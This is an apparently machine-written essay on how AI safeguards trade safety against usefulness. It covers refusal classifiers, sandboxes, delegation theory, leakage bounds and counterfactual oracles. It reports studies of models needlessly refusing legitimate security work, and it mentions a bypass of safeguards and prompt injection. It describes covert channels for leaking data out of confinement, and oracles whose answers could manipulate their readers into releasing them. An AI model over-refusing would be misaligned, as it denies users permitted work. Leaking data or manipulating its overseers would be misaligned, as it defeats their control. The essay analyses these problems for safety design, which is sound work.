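# When AI safeguards remove what a task needs

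## What safeguards take away and what tasks need

A safeguard is any measure that developers or operators take to stop an AI system from causing harm, whether the harm comes from users, attackers or the system's own aims. Many safeguards work by removing something. For example, a developer might cut the system off from the internet, strip names out of the documents it reads, keep certain subjects out of its training, or have it decline certain requests. People with legitimate work often need what was removed. The danger itself sometimes makes this loss unavoidable, but in other cases it results only from how the safeguard was built.

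In computer security, for example, an engineer who suspects a flaw in software her company runs has to find out whether an attacker could use it, fix it, and check that the fix works. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes such a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler might leave out the check that the position was inside the list, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. Google needed to understand this chain of steps to repair V8, and an attacker would need the same knowledge to exploit it.

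The engineer often goes further and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, because a suspected flaw may be harmless in practice. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should exploit the flaws in their own systems before attackers do, because ordinary flaw-finding does not predict how attacks will occur. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, or even from the patch that fixes it. Under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of October 2026, anyone can use Claude to review code and patch known problems, but Claude may block an engineer from validating an exploit until she has verified her identity.

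### What goes missing, and where the harm starts

The engineer stands to lose something different depending on what the safeguard removes.

| What the safeguard removes | Typical form | What the engineer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the world | A sandbox, which isolates the system from networks, files or people; an oracle, which can only answer questions | A way to fetch the faulty code or try the exploit on a test server |
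| Facts in the input | Redaction, which removes or masks facts in the data | The machine and account names that connect one log entry to the next |
| Knowledge in the model | Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data; filtering of the training data | An understanding of how memory errors turn into attacks |
| Freedom to optimise or act | Limits on how hard the system pursues a goal or how much it may change | An exhaustive search for the flaw, or a patch installed on every server |
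| Permission to answer | Training to refuse; a classifier, which is a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous | An answer that the model is able to give |

These removals also differ in how selectively an operator can undo them. An operator can restore a network connection or an answer for one person for one afternoon, but knowledge that a developer has kept out of training is missing for every user, including honest ones.

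Harm can start in three places. A user may misuse the system, for instance by asking for an exploit to break into a hospital's computers. An outsider may hijack it, typically by planting instructions in a web page or file that the system reads (prompt injection). Or the system itself may have wrong aims (misalignment).

The source of the risk matters because a redesign that helps with one may be useless for another. If the engineer proves her identity to the model's developer, the developer has much less reason to fear misuse and can let the model answer her. But proving her identity doesn't protect against misaligned aims or planted instructions, which would reach her AI agent even if she were using it honestly. A sandbox limits the damage that a hijacked or misaligned agent can do, but it does little about a malicious user, who can read the answer and use it outside the sandbox.

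OpenAI deals with the sources of risk separately in Daybreak, its programme for giving approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. It controls who gets access through identity checks, legal attestations and monitoring. It also names misalignment as a further risk of running models with reduced safeguards. It advises customers to keep these models away from the open internet and sensitive production systems, review what the agents do, and specify which systems they may touch. Defenders therefore get a model that can answer more of their requests but has less access to outside systems, which is a good trade-off for much security work.

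### Coupling

Coupling, where a safeguard removes something a legitimate task needs, comes in degrees. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Its mildest example asks a model to scan a private codebase for syntax errors and unused imports. The next asks for a scan for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security flaws. A stronger request also asks the model to write an exploit for anything it finds, and the strongest asks it to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them. A security engineer needs the scan and quite possibly the exploit, but doesn't need to run it on strangers' machines. A safeguard that bans the whole subject also removes help with the harmless requests, which adds almost no safety.

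Some coupling is plainly an accident of how safeguards are built. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for the same actions with different opening words, and three leading models refused one and complied with the other. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied genuine requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models, which date from 2024, refused more often when a student mentioned being authorised. They refused less often after the researchers reworded refused requests to leave the authorisation out, although the tasks were just as dangerous as before. Part of that drop may be chance, since a model that refuses once will sometimes comply on a second try.

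Coupling is unavoidable when no redesign of the safeguard can remove it, either because the useful result is itself the harmful thing or because nobody can tell harmful uses from useful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

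The engineer's exploit comes close to this. The code that confirms the flaw is the code that attacks it, so no filter on the content of the answer can keep the one and drop the other. What separates the two cases, according to Anthropic, is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. For a safeguard that works from the text alone the coupling is therefore unavoidable, while a developer who can check facts about the person has something left to try. (There is a formal version of the question, in terms of the information that the useful and the harmful output share.)

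### The curve of safety against usefulness

We can plot each way of running an AI system on a chart, with usefulness on one axis and safety on the other. The most safety that current techniques can reach at each level of usefulness forms a curve, which economists call a Pareto frontier. A developer can move along the curve by making an existing safeguard stricter or looser, but a better technique shifts the curve outward, allowing more safety or usefulness without less of the other.

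Anthropic moved along the curve when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set its security classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic expected the blocks to frustrate users and accepted this so that it could release the model generally. At the same time, it gave a few trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, so one model sat at two points on the chart.

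The company's change to its biology safeguards in August looks more like an outward shift. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic reports that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. That second claim needs a number too, because loosening the old classifier would also have reduced the blocks. Only the rate of missed harmful requests can show whether the classifier improved or just became looser. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the vaccine makers' problem is in those fields.

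For safeguards that change the model itself, Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives the shape of the curve mathematically. The "alignment tax" is the capability that a developer gives up to make a system safe. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of the model's internal states, and that training can move those states by at most a distance B. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction (a vector of length 1) that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is then

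B√(1 − τ).

When τ = 0, the developer can use the whole budget B for safety without reducing task performance. When τ = 0.36, the largest safety gain that leaves task performance intact is 0.8B, and when τ = 1 it is zero.

Young splits τ into a part fixed by the structure of the data and a part that arises because a model of limited size must crowd many features together. If m capabilities overlap with safety only through crowding, and the model's internal states have d dimensions, crowding adds about m/d on average: 0.01 for 100 capabilities and 10,000 dimensions. This part shrinks as models grow, provided m grows more slowly than d, while the part fixed by the data remains. Young proposes that laboratories plot the tax on each task against model size to see which kind they have. One weakness is that squaring discards the sign, so a high τ can equally mean that safety training improves a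 capability. τ therefore measures how entangled the two are, which only sometimes means a loss of capability. The theory also depends on the assumption about directions, and it does not cover sandboxes or classifiers, which don't change the model.

### Who sets the dial

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the word "dial" for any setting that makes a system safer but less capable when turned one way. He dislikes such dials but thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad, human-like ability) will come with several of them whatever its design. Testing before release takes people and computing power away from building the next system. Byrnes allows that some testing also helps capability, so the trade-off begins only beyond the amount a developer would have chosen anyway. Waiting for humans to understand each plan slows the system down. Giving it money, extra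 computers and unfiltered internet access makes it more capable but makes a failure harder to recover from. A system that follows laws and customs very conservatively will pass up some actions that would have been good. These examples don't prove that every design involves such trade-offs, but it is hard to imagine a developer who faces none of them.

The danger comes from competition. Some people are ambitious, optimistic, or desperate to cure a child or save a company, and nobody holds them responsible for the catastrophes they risk. Byrnes expects some of them to choose the less safe end of the dial. He would reject a proposal for having a dial only if a safe system could never do the safety research needed for the next generation of systems, even with extra time and money. Otherwise, he would make the tax as low as possible, since people evade an 80% tax more eagerly than a 0.1% one,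 and add some means of coordination, preferably with settings that outsiders can audit.

The commercial pressure is already visible. In September 2026, Anthropic again reduced its safeguards' interventions, cutting those in cybersecurity by roughly 60% per session for some users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a routing company whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

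A low safety tax may not be enough. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a tool for exploring risky competition, addresses whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. They need not, because a developer can use an outward shift of the safety-performance curve entirely to improve performance. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, is more hopeful. The usual argument that competitors will undercut a careful laboratory depends on the tax applying to everything the laboratory's systems do. Gooen suggests applying it only to the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Most of the security engineer's work would then be unaffected, but someone would have to identify the dangerous tasks reliably, which was the original difficulty with exploits.

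All of this assumes that the developer weighs safety against usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from an AI safety research group, examines when that is true. In the trade-off model, someone who wants more safety can either improve the techniques or get the developer to sacrifice more usefulness, which the essay calls raising the safety budget. The model fits a reasonable developer in a hurry, who shares that person's values and beliefs but has, say, a dangerous competitor a year behind. Such a developer already makes the trade that the person would make, so better techniques help, but pressure for a bigger budget would achieve little. The model also fits a developer who cares less about the risk but will give up a certain amount of usefulness to satisfy safety-minded staff, as long as the staff choose the concessions, because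 they will pick the ones that add the most safety within that limit.

The model does not hold when the pressure comes from third parties with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then does what satisfies them. Outside assessors focus on what they can justify to their audience, and legislators have to name countermeasures in advance and choose ones that somebody can verify. Redwood Research concludes that each measure should in these cases be judged by its safety benefit and its political feasibility, and that the loss of usefulness is only one part of that feasibility.

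Something similar happened to Fable 5. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic said the method gave access only to routine defensive work and that many weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic has an interest in describing the bypass as minor, but if that description is right, the classifier added little safety relative to the disruption it caused programmers, and the need to satisfy the government explains it much better than the trade-off model does.

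### Capability control as a goal of its own

Another response is to rule out some abilities entirely instead of weighing them against what tasks need. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They use "alignment" to mean making a model follow human intentions and values, and what those require depends on context. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Capability control sets hard limits that hold in every context. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits no matter who asked or why.

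They place the controls at three levels:

- **Data.** Developers filter, select or synthesise what the model learns from. They have to identify nearly all the material that gives rise to an ability, and if they miss some they have to retrain the model.
- **Learning.** Developers change the model's parameters or internal states, through refusal training, human feedback or unlearning. Most of these methods suppress an ability without removing it, and further training can bring it back.
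- **System.** Operators put filters, monitors and rules about the flow of information around the finished model. Some of these rules can give firm guarantees, but anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can leave them out.

Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to combine the levels because each fails in its own way. They answer two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no separate limits. They reply that dependence on context is the weakness that attackers use. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove cleanly. They reply that making an ability harder to recover already stops most realistic attackers, because their resources are limited.

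Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment itself, causes most of the alignment tax. Needless refusals suggest this, but it is hard to test because current training mixes the two so thoroughly. If the conjecture is right, separating the two goals would show where the tax arises but not reduce it, and they concede that virology is useful both to vaccine developers and to people making pathogens. A limit that applies in every context works well for ransomware, which Anthropic aims to block for all users of Fable 5 because it helps attackers far more than defenders. Such a limit works poorly for exploit development, where the context distinguishes the engineer from the attacker.

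## How to tell an unavoidable cost from an avoidable one

Taking information or options away from someone who reasons well and wants the right things can't help them and often hurts them. A safeguard that removes either therefore needs a justification from outside the task. Decision theory makes this claim precise, economics covers the case where aims differ, and information theory gives a way to work out how much of the loss a better design could avoid.

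### A decision maker with the right aims

Suppose a security engineer suspects a flaw in a server and must either patch it tonight or wait for the regular update. Patching tonight costs her 2 units in downtime. Waiting costs nothing if the flaw is harmless and 10 units if an attacker can use it, and she thinks the probability that an attacker can use it is 0.3. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 3, so she patches and pays 2. If she could first run an exploit and learn for certain whether the flaw is dangerous, she would patch only when it was, and her expected cost would fall to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A safeguard that stops her from running the exploit costs her 1.4 units on average.

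The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes such a person worse off in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. A person can choose among several acts, which we can number j, and can first make a free observation with several possible outcomes, numbered k. Let f(j, k) be the probability of outcome k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that outcome. Someone who decides without looking has to pick one act for all outcomes. Someone who looks can pick the best act for each outcome separately. The result is that

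Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the value of looking before deciding, and the right side is the value of deciding without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who has looked can still do whatever she would have done without looking. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the outcome. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Torsell traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

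The same is true of options, because the best option on a list is at least as good as the best one left after some are removed. The point therefore applies to network connections and permissions as well as to facts.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* examines the assumptions of Good's theorem. The observation must take no money, time or anything else of value. Making it must not affect the events that the decision depends on. The person must maximise expected utility and update her beliefs by the rules of probability. The paper also gives a counterexample. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance tells you the direction only to within one position. You may buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so you bet on "even"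 and lose. A glance leads you to the losing bet at every position, so you would do better not to look.

The example works only if you can't tell exactly what evidence the glance gave you. Otherwise you could reason that only a hand at 53 leaves those three positions open. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this description of the case, and it seems a weak basis for taking information away from anyone in practice. AI agents break Good's assumptions in a more ordinary way when they obey instructions an attacker has planted in a web page. Such an agent doesn't treat the text as evidence and may then work towards the attacker's aims, so it counts here as an agent with the wrong aims.

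Many safeguards blur information instead of removing it completely. The mathematician David Blackwell dealt with this case in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An experiment, in this theory, is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. An experiment σ′ is a "garbling" of another experiment σ if somebody could produce the signals of σ′ by taking those of σ and altering them, possibly at random, without looking at the world again. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three conditions that are equivalent:

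- σ′ is a garbling of σ.
- Anyone who has σ can carry out every strategy that σ′ makes possible.
- Everyone who updates by the rules of probability finds σ at least as good as σ′, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to lose.

Garbling a signal can't help, because a person with the clear signal could add the noise herself. More surprisingly, if σ′ is not a garbling of σ, then a person does strictly better with σ′ in some decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by separating the patterns of behaviour that σ makes possible from one that only σ′ allows, and using that separation to find the decision problem.

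In the engineer's case, suppose the safeguard lets her run the test but makes the report wrong one time in five. Her expected cost rises from 0.6 to 1.36. If the report is wrong two times in five, she should patch regardless of the result, and her cost is 2, the same as without the test. Noise can therefore make information worthless even when most of the reports are correct.

The converse implies that a redaction makes some honest task worse if it removes something the reader can't reconstruct from the rest. It also implies that many pairs of redactions have no general ranking, so a developer has to know the task to tell which one harms it less. If one scheme strips the machine names from a log and another strips the times, neither result is a garbling of the other. An engineer following an intruder from machine to machine would rather lose the times, while one working out the order of events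 would rather lose the names.

Removing information from a single decision maker with the right aims at best does no harm. It can help only if the decision maker's aims differ from those of whoever imposes the safeguard, or if the information would otherwise leak to someone else.

### Restricting an agent with other aims

Economists study the first possibility as the delegation problem. A principal, such as a company, needs a decision from an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can't tie payments to the decision and can only fix in advance which decisions the agent may take.

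The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. As Anesi and Seidmann set out in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009), the state of the world is a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent observes it. The principal wants the decision to equal t, while the agent wants it to equal t + b, where b is the agent's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their own ideal.

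The best restriction is a cap. If the principal forbids all decisions above c and otherwise leaves the agent free, the principal's average loss is

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3,

which is smallest at c = 1 − b. With a bias of 0.1, the principal should forbid only decisions above 0.9. With a bias of 0.4, the cap drops to 0.6. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the principal should permit a single decision, the one that is best without any information, and the agent's knowledge goes to waste. So the best restriction loosens as interests align. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, treat more general preferences and give conditions under which the principal should permit an unbroken interval of decisions. These conditions hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's.

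The best restriction can also exclude decisions in the middle of the range. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that is too keen to reach a verdict. When the evidence of murder is unclear, the jurors may compromise by convicting on a lesser charge. Judges therefore tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, which rules out that compromise. In Anesi and Seidmann's model of such cases, which has finitely many possible states, the principal tightens the restriction in steps as bias grows. A small increase in bias usually leaves the number of permitted decisions unchanged, but at certain critical values the principal drops the highest one.

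A principal may also gain by keeping the agent ignorant. Lou (2021), in *Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation*, lets the principal control both what the agent may do and what the agent learns. The effect is visible in Holmström's model with a bias of 0.2:

| Arrangement | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|
| The principal decides without any information | 0.083 |
| The agent knows t and may do anything | 0.040 |
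| The agent knows t and may not go above 0.8 | 0.029 |
| The agent may choose only 0.25 or 0.75, and knows t | 0.041 |
| The agent may choose only 0.25 or 0.75, and knows only which half t lies in | 0.021 |

The last two arrangements offer the same two options, and the principal does about twice as well when the agent knows less. An agent who knows that t is 0.4 would like a decision of 0.6 and picks 0.75, although 0.25 would suit the principal better. An agent who knows only that t is in the lower half expects it to be about 0.25, would like 0.45, and picks 0.25. Lou shows that under the best joint restriction on options and information, the agent picks what the principal would have picked from the same options with the same information. In this model, a less biased agent should get more options and more information.

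The reasoning supports giving an AI system more freedom as evidence accumulates that its aims are right, but it is less helpful for deciding how much freedom to give it at first. A cap works in these models because the agent always errs upwards and the principal knows by how much, but a developer worried about misalignment usually knows neither the size nor the direction of the bias. The models do show that the loss from a restriction depends on how much the agent knows that the principal doesn't, so the same cap causes a greater loss when the system's knowledge is hard to replace.

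### Measuring what a result gives away

When the danger is that information will reach someone else, we need a measure of how much gets out. The usual one is mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. Uncertainty itself has a measure called entropy. If something has possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In the notation of Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, the mutual information between X and Y is

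I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

An example with two independent fair coins, A and B, is enough to separate the cases that matter. Each coin is recorded as 0 or 1, and A is secret. A system computes something from the coins and gives the result to a recipient. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when the coins differ, and AND is 1 when both are 1.

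| Result the task needs | Leak about A to a stranger | Leak about A to someone who knows B |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A XOR B | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A AND B | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits on average |

AND gives 1 in a quarter of cases, and the recipient then knows that A is 1. In the other three quarters it gives 0, and A is still 1 with a probability of one third, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about A. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. A started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the result leaks 0.311 bits.

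If the task needs only B, the developer can delete A from the input and lose nothing. If the task needs A itself, the result is the secret, and no redesign can help. If the task is to compute A XOR B, deleting A from the input ruins it. But someone who doesn't know B learns nothing about A from the result, because B scrambles it completely. So if the developer trusts the system and worries only about the recipient, the loss is avoidable, because the system can use A internally and release only the XOR.

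AND lies in between. Any output from which the recipient can work out the AND leaks at least as much about A as the AND itself does, because further processing can't add information. So doing this task fully leaks at least 0.311 bits about A. If a system also reports the value of A, it leaks 1 bit, of which 0.689 bits was avoidable. In general, the leak from the result alone is unavoidable as long as the recipient gets that result, and a better design can remove the rest.

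The last column of the table shows how much the leak depends on what the recipient already knows. Someone who knows B can work out A exactly from the XOR. They learn all of A from the AND when B is 1 and nothing about A when B is 0, or half a bit on average. The system and its output are the same as before. So a developer who doesn't know what the recipient knows can't tell how much an output leaks, which is one reason it is so hard to certify a single answer as harmless.

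A developer may also settle for a partial answer. Zamani and colleagues study how much a released message can reveal about useful data when it may leak at most ε bits about private data. They compare a mechanism that has only the useful data with one that also has the private data. The second can never do worse, since it can leave the private data unused, and the coins show that it can do much better. Suppose that the useful data is the AND and that the message may leak nothing about A. A mechanism that has only the AND can't release anything useful, because anything it reveals about the AND also reveals something about A. A mechanism that also has A can release the AND when A is 1 and the result of a fresh coin toss when A is 0. The released bit is then 1 half the time whatever A is, so the bit alone reveals nothing about A. Yet a recipient who sees a 0 knows that the AND is 0, and one who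 sees a 1 can raise the probability that the AND is 1 from a quarter to a half. The message conveys 0.311 of the 0.811 bits in the AND. Hiding private data from a safeguard can therefore increase the loss of useful information. However, someone who knows B would learn 0.311 bits about A from the message.

### What a guarantee costs honest users

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply this way of thinking to language models and prove what a guarantee against leaks would cost. They start with a malicious question, the set of answers to it that would be dangerous to know, and an adversary who gives each possible answer a some probability p(a) beforehand. The leakage of an output is the expected value of

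Σ p(a | output) log₂ [p(a | output) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over the dangerous answers only. This restriction is the difference from mutual information. If an output convinces the adversary of a harmless answer, the adversary has learned something, but the developer has no reason to mind. When a question has four equally likely answers and the output settles on the dangerous one, the leakage is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

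A safeguard satisfies the bound ε if no adversary under consideration can expect to gain more than ε from any single question. This resembles differential privacy, which adds noise so that no one person's data changes a published result much. Harmless answers can combine into something harmful, so Glukhov and colleagues bound the adversary's expected gain instead of sorting answers into safe and unsafe. Over k separate questions, the total leakage is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. That term disappears if, for example, the model's answers are fully determined by the truth about the malicious question.

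The simplest safeguard that meets the bound is a randomised response. With probability t it passes on the model's answer, and otherwise it returns a safe text, such as an empty reply. The probability is

t = min(ε / worst-case leakage, 1).

An empty reply leaks nothing, so letting through only a fraction t of answers multiplies the expected leakage by t, which keeps it within the developer's limit, ε. The benefit to an honest user shrinks by the same factor. If the worst-case leakage is 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, then t = 0.05 and only 5% of answers get through. If the 0.1 bits must cover ten questions, the limit is 0.01 bits per question and only 0.5% of answers get through.

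No developer would sell a model that stays silent 95% of the time, and much of that silence comes from how simple the mechanism is. It sets t for the most dangerous question anyone could ask and applies that t to every question, including requests for recipes. The proof still holds if each question has its own t, based on how much an answer to it could leak. The model would then always answer requests for recipes. But somebody would have to estimate how much each answer could leak, which is in effect a classifier's job and subject to a classifier's limits.

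The silence also has to be uninformative. Suppose a safeguard answered questions about a suspected software flaw only when the flaw was harmless. An attacker who got no answer would know the flaw was harmful. Randomised response avoids this because the decision to stay silent doesn't depend on what the answer would have been.

A second theorem covers every safeguard that satisfies the bound, however clever. It limits how much an honest user who wants to learn something can get from an output:

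information gained ≤ ε + H(honest answer | malicious answer) + R.

The middle term is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the malicious question would still be about the answer to the honest one. R is what the output reveals about the permissible answers to the malicious question. The proof starts from the fact that an output can't reveal more about the honest answer than it reveals about the honest and malicious answers together. That total is the sum of what the output reveals about the malicious answer and what it adds about the honest answer for someone who knows the malicious one. The safeguard limits the dangerous share of the first part to ε, and the rest of that part is R. The second part can't exceed the middle term. The inequality holds for every malicious question and every adversary under consideration, so the combination that gives the smallest right-hand side sets the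 limit.

To test the theorem on the two coins, suppose the malicious question is "What is A?" and ε is 0.1. Both values of A are dangerous, so R is zero. If the honest user also wants A, no uncertainty remains once A is known, so the user can learn at most 0.1 of the 1 bit, the lowest limit possible at this ε. If the honest user wants B, a full bit of uncertainty remains and the limit is 1.1 bits, which is more than there is to learn. The limit is also 1.1 bits for the XOR, which a safeguard can indeed give a stranger without any leak. For the AND, the limit is 0.6 of 0.811 bits, so the user can't get a complete answer. This limit is looser than it could be, because at ε = 0 it allows 0.5 bits, while the best possible mechanism, the one with the fresh coin toss, conveys only 0.311.

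Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful to honest users. The theorem supports this only where honest and malicious questions overlap, and most of what people ask a model has little to do with any malicious question. The size of the overlap in a field such as virology or computer security is an empirical question. Bits also don't measure harm, since one bit may be a trivial detail or the last thing an attacker was missing. A developer therefore can't choose ε without judging what the information would be used for.

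The guarantee also has to hold against the best-informed adversary on the developer's list. If that list includes someone who knows B, the XOR leaks 1 bit in the worst case, and with ε = 0.1 randomised response answers only one request in ten. People who don't know B would have learned nothing about A, but they also lose nine answers in ten, only because the safeguard can't distinguish them from someone who does.

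### Two questions for any safeguard

If the finished result would be harmless on its own, the task can in principle be separated from the danger, and the designer should protect the inputs and intermediate steps while leaving the result alone. For example, an engineer may want to know whether the same account appears in the logs of two machines. The system needs the account names to find out, but the answer is only "yes" or "no". This separation isn't possible for an exploit, because the finished result is itself dangerous. Whether a result is harmless also depends on where the risk comes from. A patch is harmless in the hands of almost any user, but if the developer distrusts the system's own aims, someone has to inspect the patch because it could contain a backdoor.

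Some refusals of honest users are avoidable if the operator can check a fact that distinguishes those users from attackers. If both groups send identical text and the safeguard has no other information, it can stop 95% of the attackers only by turning away 95% of the honest users. Suppose instead that the operator can check for something such as an employer's confirmation, which 90% of the honest users and 5% of the attackers have. Answering only the users who have it still stops 95% of the attackers but turns away only 10% of the honest users. The fact has to be one that attackers can't simply copy into their requests.

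Good's theorem applies to the operator, who is also making a decision under uncertainty. An extra fact about the user can't make a well-run safeguard worse at its job, provided that collecting the fact has no downside. It usually does have one, since users give up some privacy and the records may leak. Still, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make a similar recommendation in *LLM Censorship*. They argue that filtering a model's outputs can't guarantee safety without severely limiting usefulness, and they advise developers to borrow access controls and user monitoring from computer security, which bring in facts from outside the text.

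## Sandboxes and systems that only answer questions

Even a system that needs nothing else from the outside world has to give its result to somebody, so it can't be perfectly isolated. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs another person's program on confidential data and wants it to do its work without passing the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to guarantee this for any program, including a hostile one.

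Lampson finds three kinds of leak. The program can store data in a file that its owner reads later. It can hide data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount on a bill that the owner has to see. Or it can use a covert channel, one not intended for communication, such as how heavily it loads the computer, which another program on the same machine can detect. Even if the effect is very faint, a suitable code will get the message through reliably, though slowly. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes to leak.

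Total isolation, where a program can't call any other program, would close all these channels. Lampson calls it "quite impractical", because even reading a file or taking turns on the processor involves the operating system. He also accepts that some programs that work unconfined will fail when confined, so he was aware in 1973 that a safeguard can remove what a task needs.

His own solution, which he calls masking, is to let the customer determine everything that goes into a channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, so the program has no influence on it. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce what the customer specifies, for instance by slowing the program down. This can be inefficient, and a customer who can tolerate a small leak may prefer just to limit how much each channel can carry. A bill with 1,000 possible amounts carries at most log₂ 1,000,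 or about 10 bits.

### Answers as influence

In Lampson's problem, the customer can safely read the result, and the danger is that someone else will learn the data. With a misaligned AI system, the person reading the result is at risk. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) finds that even oracles, systems that only answer questions, are hard to control. People ask an oracle for advice because they intend to act on it. If a company asks how to cut its costs, the answer may determine which factories it closes. The answer that makes the oracle useful is therefore also its means of influence. Masking doesn't help, because a customer who could determine the answer in advance would have no reason to ask.

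An oracle can go wrong without having hostile aims. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle designed to give the answer most likely to come true may choose a wording that makes it come true. People who ask about future risks instead want a warning that leads somebody to prevent the danger.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of the answers it could give would eventually lead people to release it. They propose two designs meant to be safe and useful even under these assumptions.

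### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle might be asked what a company's share price will be in three months. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

1. The oracle commits to an answer, o.
2. A random device triggers an "erasure" with a small probability, say 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
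4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the actual price F, and gives the oracle a reward that depends on how close o was.

Manipulating the reader gains the oracle nothing, because whenever there is a reader the reward is zero. For the erasures, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, which is a reward whose average is highest when the oracle gives its true expectation. A common one is −(F − o)². Its average value over erasures is

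−Var(F | erasure) − (E[F | erasure] − o)²,

where E is the expected value and Var is the variance, a measure of how unpredictable the price is. The oracle can't change the variance, since an unread answer has no effect on the price. It therefore does best by setting o to E[F | erasure], the expected price in a world where nobody sees the forecast. The probability of an erasure doesn't affect which answer is best, but it does affect how fast the oracle learns. At 1%, only about one question in a hundred provides any feedback.

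Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. They assumed that a published prediction would influence investors and customers, so that the actual profit would be 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit by 75%, to exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

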